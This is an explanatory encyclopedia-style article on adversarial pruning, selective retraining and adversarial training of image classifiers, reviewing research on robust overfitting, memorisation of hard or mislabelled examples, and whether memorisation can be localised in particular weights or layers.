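# Adversarial pruning and selective retraining of neural networks

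## What are adversarial pruning and selective retraining?

Adversarial pruning and selective retraining are methods for changing part of a neural network, usually an image classifier, to raise or preserve the network's resistance to inputs that an attacker has tampered with. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are weights, which set how strongly one value inside the network affects the next. Pruning removes some parameters. Selective retraining updates or resets chosen parameters and either keeps the rest fixed or limits how much they change.

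Part of this work is based on the suspicion that some parameters do more harm than good. A network may fit quirks of its training images, or even wrong labels, and it might be worth finding and removing the parameters responsible. A larger body of work uses pruning to make a robust network small enough for a cheap device.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it usually limits the change to each pixel value separately. A common budget on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or 8/255 when values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2020) define adversarial examples formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial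 Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given an input x that the network classifies correctly, z is an adversarial example if the network puts z in a different class, z lies within distance ε of x, and z is a valid input.

The most popular way to look for such a z is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker works out how the network's loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad, would change with each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. If a step carries a pixel past the budget, the attack pulls it back to the edge. In symbols, one step is

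$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the correct label, α the step size, and Π the pulling back (the "projection").

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget, and it depends a good deal on the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

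Every such figure is an upper bound, since an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. PGD can miss them because its step size is fixed, and a bad choice makes the search less effective. It can also miss them when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of its usual loss, cross-entropy, rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein showed this on a published defence. They divided the network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and PGD began to work again.

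Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an input as safe only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. A robustness gain measured only with PGD therefore deserves some suspicion, especially if it is only a percentage point or two.

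### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training: training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current state of the network. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here (x, y) is an input with its label, drawn from the data distribution D, and 𝔼 is the average over such draws. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and the condition under "max" limits the change to each pixel to at most ε. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the change that raises the loss most. The defender then chooses parameters θ in the outer minimization to keep the loss low despite that change.

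In practice nobody solves the inner problem exactly. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters on the altered images as in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. The defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images. A network of the same design trained on unaltered images reached 95.2% clean accuracy, about eight points more than the robust one.

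### Pruning

A pruning mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each parameter. Multiplying each parameter by its mask entry keeps the parameters whose entry is 1 and sets the others to zero. For example, applying the mask (1, 0, 1) to the parameters (0.8, −0.05, 1.3) gives (0.8, 0, 1.3). Sparsity is the share of parameters removed, which is one third in this example. A network with p parameters and sparsity s keeps about p(1 − s) of them, so a network with a million parameters keeps about 100,000 at 90% sparsity.

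There are too many possible masks to find the best one by testing each, so every practical method takes a shortcut. The oldest is to remove the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. A method may remove weights one by one or in whole structures, such as filters (small blocks of weights that a network slides across an image to detect a pattern). Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Pruning* that removing filters leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any hardware. Removing single weights preserves more accuracy at the same sparsity, but the scattered zeros it leaves speed up the network only a little on ordinary hardware.

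Either way, the damage usually needs repair, so most methods then fine-tune the network, training the surviving parameters further with the mask held in place. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) pruned a three-layer network for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They removed between 20% and 80% of its weights by size, then retrained it. With adversarial training, clean accuracy stayed at about 98.3% at every level of pruning. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 89.6% to 92.3%, compared with 91.2% without pruning. However, MNIST is an easy task, and even a small network has more weights than it needs for it.

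### Memorisation

Suppose that a training set contains a photograph of a cat with the label "truck". Nothing in the other photographs would lead a network to call this one a truck. If the trained network does so anyway, it has memorised the label. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure this by comparing networks trained with and without the example:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

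Here A is the training procedure, S is the training set, and h is a network that the procedure produces. The first term is the chance that such a network gives example i its listed label. The second term is the same chance if the network is trained without example i. For the cat, the first term is near 1 and the second is near 0, so the score is near 1. For a typical truck with the right label, both terms are near 1, so the score is near 0.

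Fitting an example with a high score can still be useful. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, scored 0.3 or more. Leaving those images out of training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. Many were unusual but correctly labelled pictures that helped the network with similar rare pictures in the test set. The parameters worth removing are the ones behind memorisation in a narrower sense, a fit that does not help on other examples. Fitting a wrong label is the clearest case, so researchers often add wrong labels on purpose. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of their training images a random wrong class and then studied how the network fitted them. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues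 (2024) found no widely adopted definition of memorisation, and many papers that use the word simply to mean "learning" or "fitting".

### Four interventions

Once someone has picked out a set of parameters, there are four things to do with them.

- **Delete.** Set the parameters to zero and keep them there. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, learn a mask by minimising the loss on adversarial examples, with the intention of cutting out those internal features that an attack distorts most.
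- **Penalise.** Keep the parameters but add a term to the training loss that makes some behaviour expensive. Madaan and colleagues do this too. Their extra term is the average gap between a feature's value on a clean input and its value on the adversarial version, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the gap counts.
- **Reset.** Replace the parameters with fresh random values and let training continue. Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, do this repeatedly to part of a network's later layers during adversarial training. Their target is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training goes on.
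- **Retrain.** Update the chosen parameters and freeze or restrain the others. Maini and colleagues return one layer to its starting values and train it on correctly labelled images only, with every other layer frozen. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) introduces a score for how much each module of an adversarially trained network contributes to robustness, as a guide to fine-tuning.

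In practice, methods combine these operations. Pruning with fine-tuning is deletion followed by retraining, and a reset is useful only if retraining follows. Methods also differ in how they choose the parameters, which affects what we can conclude when one succeeds. Ramkumar and colleagues choose at random within the later layers, so an improvement in robustness shows that the procedure works but is not evidence that those particular weights were at fault.

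### Two aims under one name

People prune neural networks with attacks in mind either to make them more robust, by removing harmful parameters, or to compress them while losing as little robustness as possible. The literature mostly uses "adversarial pruning" to mean the second. Piras and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness, found 26 that proposed new methods, and defined the group by the goal of reaching a given sparsity while preserving as much robustness as possible.

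The confusion is easy to fall into because the mathematics is the same. Both aims lead to the objective of adversarial training with a mask m in it:

$$\min_{m}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i)$$

where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, n is the number of training examples, and m may keep only a set number of parameters. What differs is the standard of success. A network that loses 90% of its weights and one point of robust accuracy is a good result for compression. As an attempt to remove harmful parameters it is a failure, because robustness went down. The amount to remove differs as well: compression fixes it in advance to suit a device, whereas nobody knows beforehand how many harmful parameters there are, if there are any.

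*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compresses a robust network by choosing a mask and fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, its best version had 82.1% clean accuracy and 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity. At 99% sparsity, it had 81.5% and 43.0%. Robustness fell by seven points while clean accuracy hardly changed, so checking only clean accuracy can miss the damage from compression. The method of Madaan and colleagues serves both robustness and compression, since they set out to remove vulnerable features and also got a smaller network.

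### A worked example

A classifier with two inputs can show both the benefit and the drawback of deleting a weight. The label is +1 or −1. Feature 1 is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Feature 2 is always 0.1 times the label. The classifier multiplies the features by the weights (1, 12), adds the results, and predicts the sign of the total. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2.

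For inputs with label +1, the score is 1 × 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2 when feature 1 matches the label and −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 when it does not. Both scores are positive, and the other half of the inputs is symmetric, so clean accuracy is 100%. The attacker does the most damage by lowering both features by 0.2, which reduces the score by 0.2 × (1 + 12) = 2.6. The scores become −0.4 and −2.4, both wrong, so robust accuracy is 0%.

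Now delete the second weight. The score is feature 1 alone, and the attacker can take off only 0.2.

| Inputs with label +1 | Weights (1, 12), clean | Weights (1, 12), attacked | Weights (1, 0), clean | Weights (1, 0), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 matches (90%) | 2.2 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feature 1 does not match (10%) | 0.2 | −2.4 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

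In the example, one deletion raises robust accuracy from 0% to 90% and lowers clean accuracy from 100% to 90%. The example simplifies a model that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Their model has one reliable feature and many weak ones, and they proved that no training method can avoid the trade-off in it. If the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

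Feature 2 agrees with the label on every input, in the training set or out of it, and leaving one example out of training would change nothing, so the deleted weight had not memorised anything. The feature is fragile because an attacker with a small budget can reverse it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call such predictive but fragile features "non-robust" and show that real images contain them. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network misclassified it, labelled the image with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the results. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still did well on ordinary test images, which it could not have done if the alterations had carried no real information about the classes.

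Unlike deleting a weight on a fragile feature, deleting a memorising weight can leave clean accuracy unchanged. Suppose a third feature is 1 on a single training image and 0 on every other input. That image has true label +1 and feature 1 equal to +1, but someone has labelled it −1. With weights (1, 0, −2) its score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label. Deleting the third weight corrects that prediction and doesn't change clean accuracy on test inputs. Whether it improves robust accuracy depends on the weight's size. At −2 the attacker can reduce a test score of 1 by 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6, and robust accuracy is 90% with or without the weight. At −5 the attacker can reduce the score by 1.2, and robust accuracy is 0% until the weight is deleted.

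Some adversarial examples may involve neither. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and tested whether attacks on the original also shifted the copies' outputs. Many attacks with small budgets did not, which suggests they exploited weaknesses specific to the original network's weights. Most attacks with larger budgets used fragile features.

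Memorisation's contribution to adversarial vulnerability in real networks is less clear. Wei and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the risks with no obvious link to memorisation, but *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that networks learn hard examples during adversarial training mainly by memorising them.

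## Does adversarial training memorise its examples, and does this cost robustness?

In ordinary training, a large network can fit every training image and still improve on new ones, so people usually train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. They called this robust overfitting. Most of the evidence that memorisation harms robustness comes from attempts to explain robust overfitting.

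### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Robust accuracy starts to fall soon after a drop in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training set). Robust accuracy reached 56.8% just after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The figures below are robust accuracies under PGD, converted from the error rates in the paper.

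| Dataset | Budget per pixel | Best during training | End of training | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of publicly released robust networks, and the final value varied by about nine points over the last five epochs. Robust overfitting also appeared when the budget limited the overall change to an image rather than the change to each pixel, although the fall on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 points in that case.

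The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch at which it was most robust. Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress over plain adversarial training. Researchers regarded TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, as a substantial advance, with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain adversarial training with early stopping, using the same network design and the same attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

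Choosing when to stop training by looking at the test set can inflate the result, so the researchers also chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-back training images. On a smaller network this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the 53.3% at the best epoch on the test set. Used alone, none of the usual remedies for overfitting beat early stopping. Penalties on large weights left final robust accuracy at 47.0% or lower. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and had a lower peak. Wider networks were more robust, but they also lost robustness late in training. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with a large set of extra images labelled by another network, which reached 59.8%.

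Rice and colleagues measured the decline with PGD, but it also occurs under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.7% at the best epoch to 41.8% at the last, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8%.

### Can a network memorise adversarial examples with random labels?

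Robust overfitting alone does not show that a network is memorising. Dong and colleagues tested for memorisation directly by replacing every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. Since random labels have nothing to do with the images, a network can fit them only by memorising. Ordinary networks were already known to do this, but adversarial training makes it harder because the network must give the random label to the image and to every slightly altered version the attack finds.

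With arbitrary labels, plain adversarial training never learned the labels, while TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and attacked. This difference was surprising because the two methods perform similarly on true labels. The TRADES result shows that the network has enough capacity to memorise adversarial examples with arbitrary labels, so plain adversarial training fails for some other reason.

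That reason seems to lie in the loss. TRADES minimises

$$\sum_{i}\left[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\right]$$

where f gives the network's probabilities for each class, KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The label appears only in the first term, which uses the clean image. The network can therefore memorise the clean images first and afterwards make its answers stable under attack. The training curves show this order: for about the first 25 epochs, accuracy rose on clean images and not on attacked ones.

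Plain adversarial training has no such easy first stage, since the label applies to the attacked image from the start, and the attacked image changes whenever the network does. Dong and colleagues proved a bound on how much the gradient can differ between two nearby settings of the parameters:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\|_2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\|_2 + 2\epsilon K$$

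Here J is the loss on the attacked image, L is the loss on the clean image, and K limits how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. As the two settings approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero but 2εK does not, so the gradient can jump after a tiny update. An upper bound does not prove that such jumps happen, so the researchers also measured the gradients and found that they did change abruptly. Changing the network, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the budget did not make training converge. Plain adversarial training did converge, and fitted the random labels too, when it started with the clean loss and shifted gradually to the adversarial loss.

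These results show only what a network can do with meaningless labels. Dong and colleagues studied robust overfitting to find out whether a network memorises when the labels are correct.

### One-hot labels

A one-hot label is a list with 1 for the listed class and 0 for all the others. Training on it pushes the network towards complete certainty. That is reasonable for a clear picture of a truck, but less so for a blurry picture that could be a truck or a car, once an attacker has moved it as far as the budget allows towards "car". Dong and colleagues argue that one-hot labels are in effect noisy for such images, even when the original label is correct. In their account, the network does not fit these labels at first and memorises them after the learning rate drops, which is when test robustness falls.

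They offer two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting disappears when the budget is small, as one would expect if certainty is inappropriate only for images that the attacker can move a long way. Second, different networks largely find the same images difficult. When they trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by adversarial loss, the rankings had a correlation of 0.85 (Kendall's coefficient, for which 1 means identical order). The difficulty therefore comes from the images rather than from a particular training run. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither isolates the labels as the cause.

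Their remedy tests the idea more directly. For each training image, it keeps a running average p of the network's past predictions and penalises the network for moving away from it:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \text{penalty} = w\,\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-\hat p_i\|_2^2$$

where p̂ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and w grows to 30 during training. If the network was unsure about an image early on, the penalty discourages it from becoming certain later. This technique, called temporal ensembling, raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 47.7% to 50.6% and the final accuracy from 41.8% to 49.6%. The cost was one to two points of clean accuracy. Label smoothing, which makes all labels slightly less certain by the same amount, reached 49.0% at its best and still fell to 44.4%.

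### Small-loss examples or hard examples?

If memorising certain images causes robust overfitting, leaving those images out of training should prevent it. Several groups have tried this and disagree about which images are responsible.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, sorted images by their loss at the current point in training. They had noticed that nearly all training images end up with a small loss under a weak attack, which causes no robust overfitting, while a strong attack leaves many images with small losses and many with large ones. So they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255 and removed images in various ranges of loss. Removing large-loss images from epoch 100 onwards did not prevent robust overfitting, but removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated it. They concluded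 that some small-loss images cause robust overfitting, and presented this as contradicting Dong and colleagues. They argue that as the network grows more robust, the attack becomes too weak on some images, and continuing to train on those images does harm.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They averaged each image's adversarial loss over the whole of training and defined its difficulty as

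$$d(x) = \Pr\big[\bar L(x) > \bar L(\tilde x)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big]$$

where L̄ is the average loss and x̃ is an image drawn at random from the training set. In effect, d is the share of training images that are easier than x. The images with the highest difficulty looked unusual, and some were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time. Training on the 10,000 easiest images produced no robust overfitting, while training on a random 10,000 led to the usual overfitting. With the 10,000 hardest, the network fitted its training images but did little better than guessing on attacked test images. Longer training and different optimisers did not help. Ordinary training on similarly hard images gave a usable classifier, so the failure comes from combining hard images with a strong attack.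 When they trained on all 50,000 images, the loss on the easiest tenth fell first. The loss on the hardest tenth fell mainly late in training, while robust accuracy on the test set was getting worse.

Liu and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple linear classifier. The training data come from several clouds of points, and the distance r from the centre of a cloud to the boundary between the classes sets how easy its points are. If the classifier trains only on cloud l, its robust error on all the clouds is

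$$R(r_l,\epsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big)$$

where p is the share of points in each cloud, g increases with r, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. A smaller r for the training cloud therefore means a larger error. They also showed that the gap between training on hard points and training on easy points widens as ε grows, in agreement with the experiments.

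*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* supports the case against hard images and makes the most direct claim about memorisation. It defines hard images as those the network misclassifies most often during training. In one experiment, the researchers trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images. On those images, the first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy and the second got about 0%. When the researchers left out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still classified many of them correctly under attack.

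This is close to Feldman and Zhang's definition of memorisation, which compares networks trained with and without a given example. But here the hard images were all removed from the training set together, so the network could not learn about an unusual cat from other unusual cats. The researchers also chose images that networks tend to get wrong, so some of the failure on unseen ones was to be expected. The experiment is good evidence that a network fits these images even though nothing it learns from the rest of the training set would let it classify them robustly. It is weaker evidence that each hard image is useless for classifying the others.

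A second experiment partly addresses this problem by training only on hard images. With ordinary training, the 10,000 hardest images gave almost the same clean accuracy as the 10,000 easiest (77.6% compared with 78.5%). With adversarial training, the hardest images gave 19.9% clean and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% for the easiest. Random guessing is right 10% of the time, so adversarial training on the hard images gave the network no robustness on the test set.

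An attack makes hard images much harder because the loss rises faster when the score is already low. Suppose that a classifier gives an easy image a score of 5 and a hard one a score of 1, where any positive score is correct, and that an attack lowers both by 1. With the usual loss for a two-class problem, log(1 + e^(−score)), the easy image's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.02, while the hard image's rises from 0.31 to 0.69. *Regularizing Hard Examples* proves that an attack also increases the difference in gradients between hard and easy images, and that a larger attack budget increases it further.

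Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. The benefit of removing hard images peaked when about 20% of the training set was gone. In another test, giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels barely changed robust accuracy, while doing the same to the 5,000 easiest lowered it. The correct labels of the hard images evidently contribute little to robustness.

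The same work has a mathematical model of why hard images do harm. It resembles the third feature in the earlier worked example, which was present on one training image and nowhere else. There are m normal training examples, each with a reliable feature that survives the attack, and n hard ones that lack it. A hard example has instead a "memorisation feature", which is strong on training images and weak on new ones. Adversarial training then gives the two features the weights

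$$w_{\text{reliable}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{memorisation}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, these are 0.97 and 0.24. As n grows, weight moves from the reliable feature to the useless one and robust accuracy falls. The model makes the idea precise, but it assumes the main point, that hard images contain no robust information. The proof also works only if the classifier adds a non-zero constant to its score. Without that constant, shrinking the reliable weight would not change the classifier's predictions on normal examples.

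### Can these findings be reconciled?

These findings are largely compatible, because the groups measured loss at different times. Yu and colleagues used the current loss, while the studies that blame hard images used a record of the whole run. An image can be hard for 100 epochs and have a small loss by epoch 150. Yu and colleagues separated the images whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. Many of these are probably the same images that Liu and colleagues saw the network fitting late in training.

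In their proposed remedy, Yu and colleagues treat a loss below 1.5 on CIFAR-10 as small. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%. Many images below that threshold are not easy in any ordinary sense. Dropping images once their loss is small also stops the network from fitting any image closely, including the hard ones, so the remedy's success does not show that easy images are harmful.

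If late fitting of hard images causes the damage, removing the large-loss images at epoch 100 should have helped, but Yu and colleagues found that robust overfitting remained. Perhaps enough moderately hard images were left to cause it. Liu and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they trained on the easiest 20,000, 30,000 or 40,000 images, adding more images helped only with early stopping. A direct test would sort the same images both ways during a single run and remove each group in turn.

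The measured effect also depends on the attack. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, also removed small-loss images. In both their work and that of Yu and colleagues, robustness improved under PGD but fell under AutoAttack. The table compares CIFAR-10 results with and without each change to training. *Regularizing Hard Examples* used a larger network and Adaptive Auto Attack, another strong automatic attack, so only the direction of the change can be compared across rows.

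| Change to training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss of small-loss images (Yu and colleagues) | 52.3% → 56.9% | 48.0% → 28.1% |
| Remove small-loss images (Lin and colleagues) | 52.3% → 55.5% | 48.0% → 42.9% |
| Remove the hardest 10% (*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*) | 56.4% → 56.2% | 51.8% → 52.6% |
| Soften labels in proportion to difficulty (*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*) | 56.4% → 58.4% | 51.8% → 54.0% |
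| Average past predictions (Dong and colleagues) | 52.6% → 55.8% | 47.7% → 50.6% |

Yu and colleagues expected the weakness in the first row. They multiplied the losses only to test their explanation, and they knew that this kind of scaling makes a network vulnerable to certain attacks. A second version, which perturbs the weights instead, raised AutoAttack accuracy to 50.7%. But in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, removing small-loss images did not cure robust overfitting when measured with AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Their network's accuracy fell ten points between its best epoch and its last, from 42.9% to 32.9%, while the unmodified network's fell about five.

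The case against memorising hard images is therefore better supported, and it has some independent confirmation. *Regularizing Hard Examples* reran the method of Dong and colleagues and found a gain of one point under the stronger attack. Liu and colleagues gave hard images less weight in a fast form of adversarial training, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 44.5% to 46.2%. Replacing the labels with a mixture of the true label and past predictions raised it to 51.2%. They also point out that a method that gave hard images more weight later proved vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

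Removing hard images is still a poor remedy. It lowers clean accuracy, because training on unusual images helps the network classify other unusual images, and it improves robustness by only one or two points. Softening the labels of hard images improved robustness more than removing them did, with almost no loss of clean accuracy (87.1% compared with 87.2%). This suggests the harm comes from forcing the network to be certain about these images, not from including them in the training set.

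### Memorisation and privacy

Memorised images also carry a privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to determine whether a particular image was in the training set. Earlier studies had found that adversarial training makes this easier, and Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, found in an ordinary network that images with higher memorisation scores were more exposed. They added a penalty on the variance of the losses within each batch, intended to limit memorisation of high-loss images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the share of training images that an attack identified from 20.3% to 12.4%, when the attack wrongly flagged only 0.1% of images outside the training set. Robust accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.0%, so reducing this sign of memorisation did not improve robustness. The penalty is imprecise, though, because a network can reduce the variance either by raising its small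 losses or by fitting the high-loss images better.

### Catastrophic overfitting and "over-memorization"

Generating adversarial examples with several steps of PGD is slow, so some methods use a single gradient step. These methods are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to stronger attacks suddenly collapses during training. In one such run by Lin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the final network had 87.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under PGD. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from robust overfitting, which is gradual and occurs with both single-step and multi-step training.

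Lin and colleagues propose that robust, catastrophic and ordinary overfitting share one underlying behaviour, which they call "over-memorization": the network suddenly becomes confident about certain training images and stays confident even if training continues without them. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the share of images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20% when the learning rate dropped. When the researchers removed the images whose loss had just become small and continued training, the average loss on those images rose by only about 0.01. In adversarial training, similar jumps occurred when robust and catastrophic overfitting began. Although the network had trained only on attacked images, about 90% of the images it was most confident about under attack were also among those it was most confident about without the attack.

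The evidence for a single cause is uneven. In ordinary training, removing all the confident images narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.84 to 4.63 points, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The effect was much larger in single-step training, where repeatedly altering the confident images with random distortions prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 and left 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. A different set of distortions also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the network still collapsed to zero.

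The definition of "confident" also varies widely between settings. On CIFAR-10, the threshold on the clean loss was 0.2 in ordinary training, 1.5 in multi-step adversarial training and 2.0 in single-step training, which correspond to probabilities of 82%, 22% and 14% for the correct class. For single-step training on CIFAR-100, the threshold was 4.6, or a probability of 1%, the same as a blind guess among 100 classes. A rule that covers nearly every image the network has begun to learn may prevent overfitting simply by limiting how closely the network fits anything. The proposed link between the three kinds of overfitting is interesting, but the evidence does not yet show that they share a mechanism.

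These memories might persist because the network stores them in particular weights that later updates leave alone, but Lin and colleagues measured the losses on images and did not look for such weights. In the other experiments, researchers removed images, changed their labels or altered the loss, and then let training update the whole network, so they did not isolate such weights either. The results show a good deal about which images a network memorises, but a memorised image could depend on a handful of parameters or on nearly all of them.

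## Can memorisation be traced to particular weights, neurons or layers?

Maini and colleagues made the most direct attempt to answer this question. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN without adversarial attacks, changing 10% of the labels to a random wrong class, then searched for the parameters responsible for the wrong answers. Their results therefore concern memorised labels, and apply to memorised adversarial examples only by analogy.

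### Do the last layers memorise?

In 2021, the common view was that early layers learn general features and late layers memorise. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur supported this view in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) with a measure called prediction depth. After each layer, they found the 30 training images whose internal values were closest to those of a given image, and let them vote on its class. The prediction depth is the point in the network after which every vote agrees with the final answer. Predictions for clear images settled in early layers, while those for mislabelled and confusing images settled near the end.

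Maini and colleagues first measured the size of the gradients that mislabelled and correctly labelled images produced in each layer during training. No layer received a much larger gradient from the mislabelled images than from the others. Across the whole network, though, the mislabelled images, which were a tenth of the total, contributed about as much to the gradient as all the correctly labelled images together. The two groups' gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites, stayed below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues concluded that fitting wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones.

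Some of this may be simple arithmetic. Training pushes the total gradient towards zero, and if the total is near zero, then in every layer

$$g_{\text{clean}} + g_{\text{mislabelled}} \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_{\text{mislabelled}} \approx -\,g_{\text{clean}}$$

The two parts of the gradient must then be about equal in size and opposite in direction, regardless of where the network stores information. The total gradient was much smaller than either part, and the mislabelled images contributed nearly as much as the rest even when only 1% of the labels were wrong. The gradients show that a few wrong labels affect every layer, but they are weak evidence of where memorisation occurs.

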